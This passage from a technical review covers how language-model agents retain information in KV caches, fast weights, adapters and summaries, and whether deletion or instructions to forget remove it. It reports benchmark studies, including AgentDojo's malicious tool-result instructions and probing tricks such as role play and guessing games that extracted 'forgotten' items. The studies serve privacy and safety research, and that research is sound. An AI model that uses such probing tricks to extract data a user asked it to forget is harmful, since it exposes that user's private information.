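If the old weights added information about Ulaanbaatar to the vector for "Mongolia", some of it may remain in $v_i^{\text{old}}$. Geva and colleagues' work on subject enrichment makes this plausible, as does the trace of the real answer that Ortu and colleagues found at the subject in GPT-2. The model might then still answer "Ulaanbaatar" after its weights no longer contain that knowledge, because activating the knowledge earlier would have left a copy in $v_i^{\text{old}}$.

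The copy in the cache might be incomplete. The old weights might have added too little about the capital for the edited model to recover it. Dotsinski and colleagues' result for Pythia suggests that models differ in where they represent such facts. The edit could also affect the upper layers, which have to extract the answer. If the conversation never mentioned Peru or anything related to it, the cache would probably contain nothing useful about Peru's capital.

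An experimenter could test this by continuing the conversation twice with the edited model, once from the old cache and once after recomputing the cache from the same text. If the model named Ulaanbaatar only with the old cache, the cache would have preserved something the weights had lost. The text would have to omit the capital's name, or the model could copy it.

This could not happen under the pure unitary view, in which active memories are a subset of long-term memory. A transformer's weights and cached vectors are separate sets of numbers, and changing one does not automatically change the other.

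But the cached vectors are not independent of the weights either, because they have an effect only when the model computes queries that match them. Imagine that a developer reverses the sign of every weight that produces the queries and keys of one head. For any new text, both signs change, and

$$(-q)\cdot(-k) = q\cdot k,$$

so the model behaves exactly as before. But with a key cached before the change, the product is $(-q)\cdot k = -(q\cdot k)$. The tokens that used to match best now match worst. Two models can thus give identical answers to every text and still be unable to use each other's caches.

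A small edit to the weights would probably do much less damage, because most queries would change only slightly. Unchanged weights can use old keys. In *HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Llama model computed keys for texts of 128,000 tokens before it received any question. Sixteen of its heads then processed each question by itself and used the stored keys to select 2,048 tokens of the text. The selection contained the answer for 80.9% of the questions, compared with 69.3% for a standard keyword search. The weights stayed the same throughout, so this does not test the effect of an edit.

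### Separate contents in a shared code

A running session can therefore contain information that the weights do not, stored as vectors that only suitable weights can use. This combination of separate contents and a shared code does not perfectly fit either psychological view.

The contents of a language model's context fit Norris's account, because the link between Bob and Thailand is new, temporary and outside the weights. But Norris and Baddeley expect specialized stores, whereas a KV cache uses vectors of the same general kind for names, facts and bindings, which is closer to Cowan's single medium.

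Cowan's view also explains why a familiar word in the context activates so much stored knowledge. He might describe the cached vectors as new long-term records, formed as soon as the model attends to several things together. But these records normally disappear with the cache and leave the weights unchanged. Calling them long-term memory would preserve the theory mainly by changing what the term means. Norris made a similar complaint about rapid learning in people.

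The separate-store view better describes how a model holds an address or a new binding. Both views may be partly right about the capital of Mongolia, because reading the name activates knowledge in the weights and the cache may then preserve some of the result. The shared code does not make the session's contents easier to delete. As long as the weights remain suitable, the model can keep using what it has already read, even if the original record is gone.

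## The view that context is a temporary change to the weights

The unitary and separate-store views disagree about how a model's context relates to its weights, but both treat them as different things. On a third view, they are one kind of memory whose parts change at different speeds. Training changes the weights slowly, over a large amount of text, while each new token in a session makes a quick, temporary change of the same kind.

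### Fast weights

*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) traces the idea to the 1980s, long before the transformer. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut studied a network that added together two sets of weights with different learning rates. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber used two networks. The first, slow network learned its weights through ordinary training. It then read an input step by step and changed the weights of the second network as it read. These fast weights served as a short-term memory.

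Schlag and colleagues showed that a simplified form of attention works in the same way. Ordinary attention exponentiates the match between the query and each key, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. Without these two steps, the output for a query $q$ is the sum of the values, each multiplied by the match between its key and the query:

$$\sum_j v_j\,(k_j \cdot q) = \sum_j v_j k_j^{\top} q = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^{\top}\Big)\, q = Mq.$$

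The outer product $v_j k_j^{\top}$ is a matrix containing the product of each entry of $v_j$ with each entry of $k_j$. $M$ is the sum of these matrices over all tokens read so far. $M$ does not depend on the query, so the software can keep it and discard the individual keys and values. Reading a token adds one outer product to $M$, much as a training step adds a small change to a weight matrix.

Researchers call this linear attention. Ordinary attention can't be reduced to such a matrix, because the exponential keeps the query inside the sum. But linear attention is becoming more popular and already appears in some large models, as Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues note in *Cartridges* (2025).

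Like Cowan's view, the fast-weight view has only one kind of memory. But it does not predict, as Cowan's does, that deleting a long-term record also clears short-term memory, because the fast and slow weights are different numbers.

### Subtracting a token

If reading a token adds a matrix to $M$, subtracting that matrix should make the model forget the token. Suppose a model with a single layer of linear attention has read two tokens from the woman's delivery instructions, with these made-up vectors:

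| Token | Key | Value | Outer product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $(1, 0)$ | $(3, 1)$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ |
| noon | $(1, 1)$ | $(0, 2)$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ |

The two products add up to

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and a later token with the query $(1, 2)$ gets the output $(3, 7)$. Subtracting the product for "Alder" leaves only the product for "noon", and the output becomes $(0, 6)$. A model that had read only "noon" would give the same output, because the match between its key and the query is 3, and 3 times $(0, 2)$ is $(0, 6)$. The deletion is exact, provided that the remaining tokens keep their positions. If the software has kept only $M$, however, it must first compute the key and value for "Alder" again, so it needs the word it is trying to forget.

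The method fails once there is a second layer. Suppose "noon" has the query $(1, 0)$ in the first layer, which matches both keys with a strength of 1. Its output from that layer is then $(3, 1) + (0, 2) = (3, 3)$. Without "Alder" it would have been $(0, 2)$. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the second layer use each token's vector as both its key and its value. The product that "noon" adds to the second layer's matrix is then

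$$\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 9 \\ 9 & 9 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Subtracting the second-layer product for "Alder" does not correct this. As with a KV cache, exact deletion would require recomputing "noon" and every other token after the address.

Some newer designs make subtraction inexact even in one layer. A matrix whose keys have $d$ entries can hold at most $d$ associations without interference, and a long text soon exceeds that. Schlag and colleagues therefore replaced simple addition with a rule that corrects what the matrix already holds:

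$$M_i = M_{i-1} + \beta_i\,(v_i - M_{i-1}k_i)\,k_i^{\top},$$

where $\beta_i$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the new value replaces the old one. (This version leaves out some scaling.) *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) points to the main difference from linear attention, which is that each update now depends on the earlier fast weights.

Suppose a later token has the same key as "Alder", $(1, 0)$, with the value $(0, 2)$ and $\beta = 1$. The rule looks up the old value, $(3, 1)$, and replaces it with the new one, so nothing about "Alder" remains. If the software then tried to delete "Alder" by subtracting its original product, the value stored under that key would become $(0, 2) - (3, 1) = (-3, 1)$, which would put information about the address back into the memory.

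More generally, the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that once a model has folded an observation into a fixed-size memory, that observation can't be individually recovered or removed. A KV cache at least has a separate entry for each token, though deleting the entry is not enough to remove the token's information.

### An equivalent change to the MLP

Linear attention is a special case, but Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for ordinary transformers in *Learning without training*. They showed that removing part of the context and making a particular change to the weights of the MLP that follows attention in each layer leaves the output exactly the same.

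Let $a$ be the attention output for the current token when the context lacks some passage, such as the woman's address, and let $a + \delta$ be the output when the passage is there. If $W$ is the first weight matrix of the MLP, the change is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}.$$

To see that this works, multiply the changed matrix by $a$. Since $a^{\top}a = \lVert a \rVert^2$,

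$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + W\delta = W(a + \delta).$$

The rest of the MLP receives the same input as before, so it produces the same output. The change has rank 1, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single vector. It is also the smallest change that works, as measured by the sum of its squared entries.

The formula requires that $a$ is not zero, and in this simple form it assumes that the attention output reaches the next layer only through the MLP. Real transformers also add the attention output to the MLP's output, so the equivalence needs a second correction, a vector equal to $\delta$. With both corrections in every layer, the result holds for a whole stack of layers. Dherin and colleagues checked it on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression. The outputs with the context and the outputs with the corrections in place of the context agreed to about one part in a million.

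However, the model's weights don't actually change during or after the session. Dherin and colleagues describe the update as a different computation that would have had the same result. The identity also holds for networks with random weights, so we can't infer from it alone how a trained model remembers anything.

The change is also specific to the token that the model is processing. Suppose $W$ leaves vectors unchanged, and the context turns one token's attention output from $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 2)$ and another's from $(0, 1)$ into $(3, 1)$. The formula gives

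$$\Delta W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first change has no effect on the second token, since $\Delta W_1$ times $(0, 1)$ is zero. A model that stored its context in its weights would need a single change that worked for every question.

Dherin and colleagues did find an approximate change of this kind for a transformer with one layer. They computed the exact changes for up to 100 sample queries and fitted a single matrix to them. The more samples they used, the closer the model came to its normal output on 100 new queries. In another experiment, they trained the MLP directly on the examples in a prompt, and the weights changed in much the same direction as the formula predicts. This second result is better evidence for the fast-weight view than the identity is, because it suggests that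 reading examples can have an effect similar to training on them. But both experiments used linear regression, which is far simpler than language.

The formula does not provide a way to delete anything either. To calculate $\delta$ for the woman's address, the software has to run the model with and without the address. The run without it already gives the result that deletion is meant to produce.

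### Nested Learning

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of different update speeds to the whole model. They define a memory as any "neural update caused by an input", whether the input is a training document or a word in a conversation. In a standard transformer, attention adapts to every token, but the MLPs don't change after training. They compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form lasting new ones. They also describe training as in-context learning with all the training data as the context.

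Their alternative lies between the two extremes and uses a chain of MLPs that update at different rates. One might change after every 512 tokens and another after every 2,048. The MLPs that update more often adapt faster but also lose what they have learned sooner. In one version, these faster MLPs return to a learned starting point at the end of each context, so their changes are temporary. Other versions have no such reset.

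The researchers tested this in a family of models called Hope. They modified Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights and had them learn categories of text that arrived a few at a time. The modified models were more accurate than the originals, which had only the context to learn from. In another test, models learned to translate from two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. The ordinary model did much worse when it had to learn both, while a Hope model with three extra levels of memory did almost as well as the ordinary model had on each language separately.

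Compressing the context into weights also made retrieval less accurate. Among models trained from scratch, a transformer found a number hidden in a text of 16,000 tokens 94.2% of the time, compared with 78.2% for a version of Hope without ordinary attention. When the text contained several similar items, the scores were 61.4% and 14.8%. A version of Hope that kept ordinary attention did about as well as the transformer. Keeping a separate entry for every token seems to preserve exact details, such as an address, better than a memory of fixed size.

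These tests measured learning and recall, not deletion. The design might make deletion harder, because Behrouz and colleagues want it to resist forgetting. If a fast MLP loses knowledge that a slower one still holds, that knowledge can "circle back" to the fast one. An address deleted from one level could return the same way.

### A trained cache

Other researchers keep the standard transformer and train a replacement for a long text. Eyuboglu and colleagues train a KV cache, which they call a cartridge. They freeze the model and initialize the cartridge with the keys and values of the text's first tokens. The model writes questions and answers about passages from the whole text. Training then adjusts the cartridge until the model, using only the cartridge, makes nearly the same predictions on these questions and answers as it does with the passage in its context.

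When the researchers trained a cartridge on the raw text instead of the conversations, the model could recite the text almost perfectly but answered other kinds of questions poorly. Cartridges trained on the conversations matched the performance of the full text while using 38.6 times less memory on average. One cartridge covered a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, although the model could read only 128,000 tokens at once. The researchers could also load two cartridges together and ask questions that needed both.

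A cartridge is difficult to classify as either context or weights. The model attends to it as it would to any cached text, but its contents come from training. This is hard to reconcile with a sharp distinction between context and weights, but it is what we would expect if they are one kind of memory.

Deleting a whole cartridge is simple, because the model itself has not changed. Deleting one sentence from it is much harder, since training has adjusted all the vectors together and they no longer stand for particular tokens. The safest method would be to train a new cartridge on the text without the sentence. For a model with 8 billion weights, training one took about 30 minutes on eight high-end processors. The developer would also have to delete any practice conversations that mentioned the sentence.

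### Writing context into the model

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, go further and write the context into the model's MLPs. The model first generates questions that the context would help answer, then answers them with the context in view. Training then adds new weights so that the model gives similar answers without the context. Zhang and colleagues cite the result by Dherin's team as a reason to think that changes to the MLPs can make up for missing context.

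One version of Cortex changes the existing weight matrices using LoRA, a widely used technique that replaces a matrix $W$ with $W + BA$. $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ only a few rows, so there are far fewer numbers to train. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 update has 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The other version adds new units to each MLP. In both cases, the developer can merge the additions into the model, which then runs without any separate memory.

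To measure success, the researchers calculated how much of the benefit of the context remained after they took it away:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before training}}{\text{score with the context} - \text{score before training}}.$$

The two scores without "context" in their names come from tests where the model worked without the context. The researchers also checked how well the model kept its other abilities. They tested models with 4 to 120 billion weights on five kinds of task, including learning new facts, using unfamiliar programming tools and adopting a persona.

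In the longest test, a model with 14 billion weights learned 50 facts one after another. The version with new units recovered 88.9% of the benefit, compared with 28.5% for the best earlier method, and kept 99.8% of the model's other performance. The model gave the new fact 95.3% of the time when asked directly, but answered only 49.4% of the questions that required reasoning from it. On a test of airline and retail tasks, training with the version of Cortex that changes existing matrices lowered one model's success rate from 60.3% to 56.3%.

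Training on later facts can reduce a model's accuracy on earlier ones, even when the weights added for the earlier facts stay frozen. To prevent this, Cortex keeps old questions and trains the model on them again during each update. With this retraining, both versions still answered more than 96% of questions about the earlier facts correctly after 25 further updates. Without it, accuracy fell to 40.5% for the version with new units and 8.0% for the other.

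This practice would complicate deletion. Suppose an agent learned the woman's address in its seventh update and has made 43 updates since. If the developer has kept the updates separate, it can remove the seventh. But the model practiced questions about the address during later updates, so those may have preserved some of it. The later updates were also made with the seventh in place, so removing it could affect what the model learned afterward. This is much like the problem with "noon" in the second layer, except that here the later items are weight updates. The stored questions might also mention the address.

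Training the model to refuse questions would not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues wrote instructions not to answer questions about certain subjects into several models. In one model, Cortex recovered 97–100% of the effect of the instructions, but the model's scores on tests of what it was supposed to keep fell to 76–83% of their original level. In another model, which learned several of these instructions at once, Cortex recovered only 35–57% of the effect. The researchers caution that a refusal does not show that the knowledge is gone.

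### When discarding an adapter is enough

The work needed to delete a user's information depends on which weights the agent's developer trained on it. If the developer trained one model on the notes of thousands of users, the only exact way to delete the woman's data is to retrain the model without it. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, the difficulty of deleting from weights is one reason most deployed agents store their memories as records outside the model.

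A developer can avoid the problem by giving each user an adapter, a small set of extra weights for a model that otherwise stays frozen. *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) proposes a system that stores everything it learns about a user in a separate folder of about 2 to 5 megabytes. The folder contains a LoRA adapter, vectors that steer the model's output, and settings that influence which shared adapters the model uses. If no information about the user ever enters the shared weights, deleting the folder removes everything the system has learned about that person.

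Deleting the folder would remove too much for the woman at 12 Alder Road, who wants the agent to forget where she lives but still remember the bookcase. The developer would have to train a new adapter on her remaining records. *U-CAN* (2026) describes such retraining as the gold standard for exact removal, but often impractical to do for each request. It should be more practical for an adapter trained on only one user's data than for one that many people share.

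Researchers are also trying to make individual memories in weights expire. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) lists this as a requirement for usable memory in weights, along with keeping facts that are still valid. At present, facts may fade unintentionally. *Route to Remember* (2026) reports that a model trained on a user's information did well with recent facts but forgot them as they aged. The model also failed to detect when a fact had never been recorded. After an address is successfully deleted, an agent with this weakness might make one up instead of asking for one.

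*Route to Remember* suggests using shared weights for patterns found across many users, such as a common way of doing a task, with each user's own memory in an adapter on top. This would be efficient, but deleting a user's adapter would not remove that person's contribution to the shared patterns.

Adapters can also hide knowledge that remains in the model. The method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) trains an adapter to make a model forget something and leaves the original weights unchanged. Removing the adapter restores the original computation and the knowledge the adapter was suppressing. Discarding an adapter can therefore delete information or bring it back, depending on what the developer trained the adapter to do.

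Discarding the woman's adapter would remove her information from the weights if the developer had never trained the shared model on her data, had not merged the adapter into it and had kept no other copies. The developer would also have to delete the records and practice questions used in training, or the next adapter could learn the address again. Even then, unloading the adapter would not change the keys and values that the model had already computed with it in a running session.

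## Whether deleting a memory record clears a running session

An agent's software can delete a memory record after the agent has read it but before the session ends. In September 2026, Yao and colleagues tested whether the agent then stops using the information in that session. They also worked out how much of a session an agent must redo to forget one item completely, and built a system that redoes only that part.

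### A twin without the item

Yao and colleagues treat a session as a series of steps. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as a message, a retrieved record or a tool result, and moves to a new state:

$$R_t = F(R_{t-1}, o_t).$$

$F$ stands for everything the model and its software do in one step. Suppose the item to forget, $z$, first arrives at step $\tau$. The twin in the counterfactual standard starts from the same state and receives the same observations, except that $z$ is missing at step $\tau$:

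$$R_t^{-z} = F(R_{t-1}^{-z}, o_t^{-z}), \qquad o_\tau^{-z} = o_\tau \setminus \{z\}, \qquad o_t^{-z} = o_t \text{ for } t \neq \tau.$$

As before, an exact deletion operation $U$ must turn the final state $R_T$ into $R_T^{-z}$. For a model that picks its words partly at random, the requirement is

$$D\big(P(\cdot \mid U(R_T, z)),\; P(\cdot \mid R_T^{-z})\big) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $P(\cdot \mid R)$ is the distribution of what an agent in state $R$ does next, $D$ measures the distance between two distributions, and $\varepsilon$ is small.

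### Eleven steps out of fifty

Suppose the item enters at step 40 of a 50-step session. The agent and its twin start alike and receive the same observations for 39 steps, so $R_{39} = R_{39}^{-z}$. The software can therefore reuse the agent's first 39 steps for the twin's session.

Step 41 starts from a state that contains the item, so its results may depend on the item, as may the results of every later step up to 50. A remark about the weather at step 45 probably doesn't depend on a home address, but to be certain, someone would have to trace the influence of individual tokens through the model. Yao and colleagues assume nobody can do this, so they treat everything from step 40 onward as affected.

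The software therefore returns to $R_{39}$ and runs steps 40 to 50 again without the item. That makes

$$T - \tau + 1 = 50 - 40 + 1 = 11$$

steps, compared with 50 for a full restart. If the item had arrived at step 2, the software would have to rerun 49 steps and would save almost nothing.

In the worst case, where the item changes every state from step 40 onward, any exact method that can only read saved states or run $F$ needs at least 11 steps. $R_{39}$ is then the last saved state that also belongs to the twin's session, which ends 11 steps later, and each run of $F$ advances that session by one step. The proof doesn't cover methods that edit a state directly. It counts steps, not computing time, which depends on how much the model has to read and write in each step.

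Replay is provably exact only under three conditions. The model must generate its output deterministically, or the software must reuse the same random numbers. The later observations must be the ones the twin would have received, which requires the software to reproduce what each tool would have returned. Finally, the agent must not have taken any irreversible action outside the session. For example, if it has already paid a courier, rerunning the session won't undo the payment.

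### How selective replay works

Yao and colleagues' system, selective replay, labels every message, tool result, summary and plan with its sources. When the agent receives a request to forget an item, the system looks up where that item first entered the session. The request can come from the user, but it can also come from a security program that detects, for example, malicious instructions in a web page the agent read an hour ago.

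The software then cuts the KV cache back to the last checkpoint before that point. This works because the earlier keys and values don't depend on later tokens. A checkpoint records only a position in the cache and a few other details, which take up at most 4.4 kilobytes. If the nearest checkpoint in the 50-step example were at step 35, the software would rerun 15 steps and end in the same state.

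Next, the software removes the item from every later observation and has the model write new answers, summaries and plans to replace those that depended on it. It simulates any tool call with outside effects so that a payment, for example, doesn't go out twice.

### Three test suites

Yao and colleagues adapted 100 sessions from LongMemEval, which tests the long-term memory of chat assistants, 100 from ToolSandbox, which tests tool use in conversation, and 80 from AgentDojo, which tests agents against malicious instructions in tool results. Their main model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and they repeated the tests on Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 7 billion each.

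Each session began with ordinary work. The item then arrived from the agent's memory or in a tool result. The model used it in at least one answer and, in some suites, also in a summary or a plan. The researchers copied the resulting state several times and applied a different method of forgetting to each copy. Finally, they gave the agent a task that usually called for the item, such as scheduling an appointment near the user's home.

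They counted a leak if the item appeared in the agent's answer, in the input to a tool or in a new memory record. They also compared the agent's tool calls with those of an agent that had gone through the whole session without the item. In the table, a difference of zero means that the two made the same calls:

| Method | Leaks, LongMemEval | Leaks, ToolSandbox | Leaks, AgentDojo | Difference in tool calls | Tokens recomputed |
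|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 36 |
| Delete the memory record | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 36 |
| Tell the model to forget | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 55 |
| Remove the source text | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 200 |
| Remove the source and everything derived from it | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 36 |
| Redact the item's wording and rebuild the session | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 220 |
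| Selective replay | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 133 |
| Full reset with a cached prefix | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 202 |
| Full reset | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1,235 |

Deleting the record gave exactly the same results as doing nothing. In ToolSandbox, 98% of the leaks under these two methods were in tool inputs that determine where an action goes, so the deleted information still affected what the agent did.

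Removing everything derived from the item stopped the leaks but deleted too much. It left the agent with no summary or plan, while the twin would have had different versions of both. Filtering the agent's tool inputs could not replace cleaning up the session, because a policy that kept the item out of certain inputs still let it through in free text in 92% to 100% of sessions.

### Leaks through summaries

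Removing the source text often failed because the model had already repeated the information in its own words. When the model had not yet produced anything from the item, removing the source prevented leaks. Once the model had used the item in an answer, a plan and a summary, it leaked the item in 33% to 97% of sessions, depending on the suite. The low figure for AgentDojo in the table seems specific to Llama, because the other two models leaked the item there in at least 92% of sessions.

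In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in external memory. They planted random codes in 50 chat histories, deleted them from the stored messages and then tried to get an agent to reveal them. The agent ran on Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights. When it had stored only the messages, deletion reduced the share of codes they could recover from 79% to zero. When it had stored summaries of key facts, deletion left the share at 21%. GPT-4o-mini gave similar results.

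Deletion worked in that study when it included the summaries. Rewriting the summaries from the cleaned messages, dropping them, or replacing the code with a redaction mark each reduced recovery of the code to zero. However, a random code is much easier to find and replace than a paraphrased address.

### What replay saves

Selective replay matched the full reset in every suite while recomputing 133 tokens on average instead of 1,235. Most of the saving came from reusing the part of the session before the item arrived. Ordinary prompt caching can do this too, and a full reset with a cached prefix recomputed only 202 tokens.

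The rest of the saving came from turns after the item's arrival that were unrelated to it. Their text would have been the same in the twin's session, so the model only had to reread it, which is much faster than writing it one token at a time. The software must know which turns are unaffected to do this. In the main comparison, half of the 12 turns after the item arrived were unrelated to it by design, and the test program kept track of them. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that identifying unaffected turns takes better tracing than their proof assumes. When every later turn depended on the item, selective replay saved nothing over a reset with a cached prefix.

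The number of recomputed tokens also depended on when the item arrived, as the proof predicts. In LongMemEval, moving the item from the first turn to the last reduced the number from 1,218 to 162. The full reset always recomputed 1,330 tokens.

The researchers gave both agents the same random numbers to test whether their outputs matched when the model chose its words partly at random. Selective replay produced exactly the same text as the full reset in all 450 trials, while redacting and rebuilding did so in about 1%. With different random numbers, the researchers detected no difference between selective replay and the full reset, though they note that this doesn't prove the two are equivalent.

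### Telling a model to forget

The researchers could still draw out an item after the model had been told to forget it. They tried six methods in 30 sessions per suite, such as asking for the item directly, asking for a list of what the model knew, and starting a sentence for the model to complete. At least one method worked in every session. Asking what the model had been told to forget was enough in 87% to 100% of cases. The instruction to forget had appeared partly successful in the main comparison and completely successful in AgentDojo, but the final task in AgentDojo never called for the item.

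That question may make the item too easy to recover. The instruction had the form "forget $z$", so if it spelled out the item, the model could have read the answer from the instruction. Still, listing and step-by-step reasoning also recovered items that a direct question did not.

Larger and newer models have the same problem. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 135 requests from simulated users to forget something they had mentioned in earlier conversations. In one setup, the model received the full conversation history, including the request, with nothing removed. To earn credit, a model generally had to treat the item as unavailable after the request and give the right answer in a copy of the conversation without the request. GPT-5.6 Luna did this for 26.8% of the questions and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for 53.6%. When the researchers used tricks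 such as role play or guessing games, the models protected the item only 27.6% and 32.9% of the time, respectively.

DeepSeek scored higher, but it correctly answered only 46% of the questions about facts that nobody had asked it to forget. In 66 of its 81 failures on these questions, it replied that it didn't have the information. Forgetting this way also fails the counterfactual standard.

A smaller test, ForgetBench's *When you tell a model to forget, does it actually forget?* (2026), covers ten models, including several leading ones from the first half of 2026. Scores for keeping an item hidden under questioning ranged from 50 out of 100 for GPT-5.5 to 83 for Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5 scored only 50 for removing the item from its files and notes. This is weak evidence, since the team is anonymous and used only 42 conversational items and 19 agent tasks, but it suggests that a model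 can learn to avoid revealing something without deleting its stored copies.

Studies of models' internal states support the same conclusion. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that a concept the model had been told to suppress was harder to recover from its vectors than one the text simply mentioned, but far easier than one that was absent. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) reports that telling a model not to mention something can even make it more accessible, especially when a long distracting passage follows.

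### Taking back a reason

A model can also react too strongly when someone withdraws information. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told models to choose the candidate with priority or, if there was none, the one with the highest score. In one example, candidate B had priority and the highest score. They then withdrew the statement about priority and asked again. The right answer was still B because it had the highest score, and an identical model that had never read the statement would also have chosen B.

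All ten models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, almost always answered correctly the first time. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. Many models seemed to treat the withdrawal as a reason to reject B. Letting them reason briefly before answering raised the 46.7% figure to 74.5%. Telling them to consider the remaining evidence helped by an average of only 3.2 percentage points across four kinds of task.

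In this experiment, the models did not keep the withdrawn statement as a reason for their answer, but they still behaved differently than if they had never read it. Similarly, an agent that forgot the woman's address might abandon the Riverside depot even if that depot was also the cheapest.

### Acting on a preference without stating it

All the leak rates so far were measured by looking for the item in the agent's text. Yao and colleagues also tested whether forgotten information could affect an agent's choices without appearing in its text. In 30 scenarios, an agent chose between two nearly equivalent providers after the user had ruled one out and later revoked that preference. The researchers ran each scenario twice, swapping the providers' order.

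Agents that had never been told about the preference avoided the provider 32% of the time. This is the right baseline, rather than an even split, because the agents apparently had some other reason to favor that provider.

| Method | Avoided the provider | Stated the revoked reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100% | 0% |
| Delete the memory record | 100% | 0% |
| Tell the model to forget | 100% | 0% |
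| Remove the source text | 80% | 0% |
| Redact the item's wording and rebuild the session | 100% | 0% |
| Selective replay | 32% | 0% |
| Full reset | 32% | 0% |

A test that only searched for the preference in the agent's output would have passed every method, including doing nothing. Redacting and rebuilding had prevented all leaks in the main comparison, but it had no effect here. Telling the software to redact the provider's name as well lowered the rate to 35%. Even with that change, the rate for removing the source stayed at 80%, because this method left the model's own notes in place.

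The test is small, and the two options were so similar that a slight influence could determine the choice. If more were at stake, other considerations might outweigh a leftover preference.

Nobody seems to have repeated this test with a leading model, but related evidence suggests that unneeded text in the context can affect one. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, gave eight models 24 workplace decisions between a more cautious and a less cautious option. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option about half the time without any extra text, and almost never after reading an account of things going wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 chose it 41% of the time without extra text, under 1% after an account of things going badly, and 83% after an account of things going well.

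Such accounts may be a legitimate reason for caution, but Zheng and colleagues also found an effect on a task with only one correct answer, in which five open models had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. A favorable review of a competing product's packaging or appearance made the models about 19 percentage points more likely to choose that product wrongly, and a critical review made them about 17 points more likely to do so. In the workplace decisions, instructing the models to read the material critically reduced the effect of bad accounts by about 37% but did not reduce the effect of good ones.

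The study makes it plausible that information a user has withdrawn would keep influencing a large model as long as it stayed in the context. It doesn't measure failed deletion, because no one asked these models to forget anything.

### Results that followed from the design

Deleting a record made no difference, as was certain in advance. Once a session has read a record, the model works from its weights, its context and the KV cache. Deleting the record changes none of these, so an agent that generates text deterministically must continue exactly as before. The match between selective replay and the full reset was also expected because, as Yao and colleagues point out, the proof guarantees it.

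The experiment was more informative about how often the agents used the leftover information. They could have ignored an address they had read several turns earlier, but they used it in 86% to 100% of sessions. The failures of the partial methods were also informative, especially in the behavioral test.

The experiment adds only a little to the debate between the unitary and separate-store views. The session could still use an item after its record was deleted, but only because the software had already copied the record into the context. The experiment doesn't show how much a session depends on knowledge in the weights, because the researchers deleted nothing from them.

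In everyday use, a user normally asks for deletion in the conversation, so the model also reads the request. The outcome should then be more like that of an instruction to forget than that of a silent deletion. The agent may become more careful about mentioning the item, but the probing tests give little reason to rely on this.

The experiment used models far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Deleting a record leaves the session's copy untouched whatever the model's size, but a larger model might use that copy more or less often. Independent evidence on this exact point is scarce. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from the same month, lists the residual influence of deleted items in editable memory systems as untested.

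### Old values that interfere with new ones

Research on overwritten information is closer to this question and includes much larger models. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) borrowed a method from the study of human memory to test models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion weights. They gave each model a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as one tool replacing another, and asked for the latest value in each category. As the number of updates grew, all the models made more mistakes, often by returning an outdated value. People doing similar tasks also make mistakes at first, but beyond a certain point further updates have little additional effect on their accuracy.

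Telling the models to forget all earlier values of a category improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates. Many of the remaining errors were values from just before the instruction, as if the instruction had drawn attention to them. The researchers got better results by inserting a fake question about the values so far, with a fake answer, and then presenting the remaining updates as a new task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. But this method makes a model give less weight to everything that came before, so it can't be used to remove one item and keep the rest.

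Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested 39 models on a similar task. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300. More than half of the errors were earlier values from the same category. Chattaraj and Raj found no significant relationship between model size and resistance to this interference, whereas Wang and Sun had found that larger models resist it better. Scores varied widely between models. On a scale with a maximum of about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170 and OpenAI's o1 scored 22.

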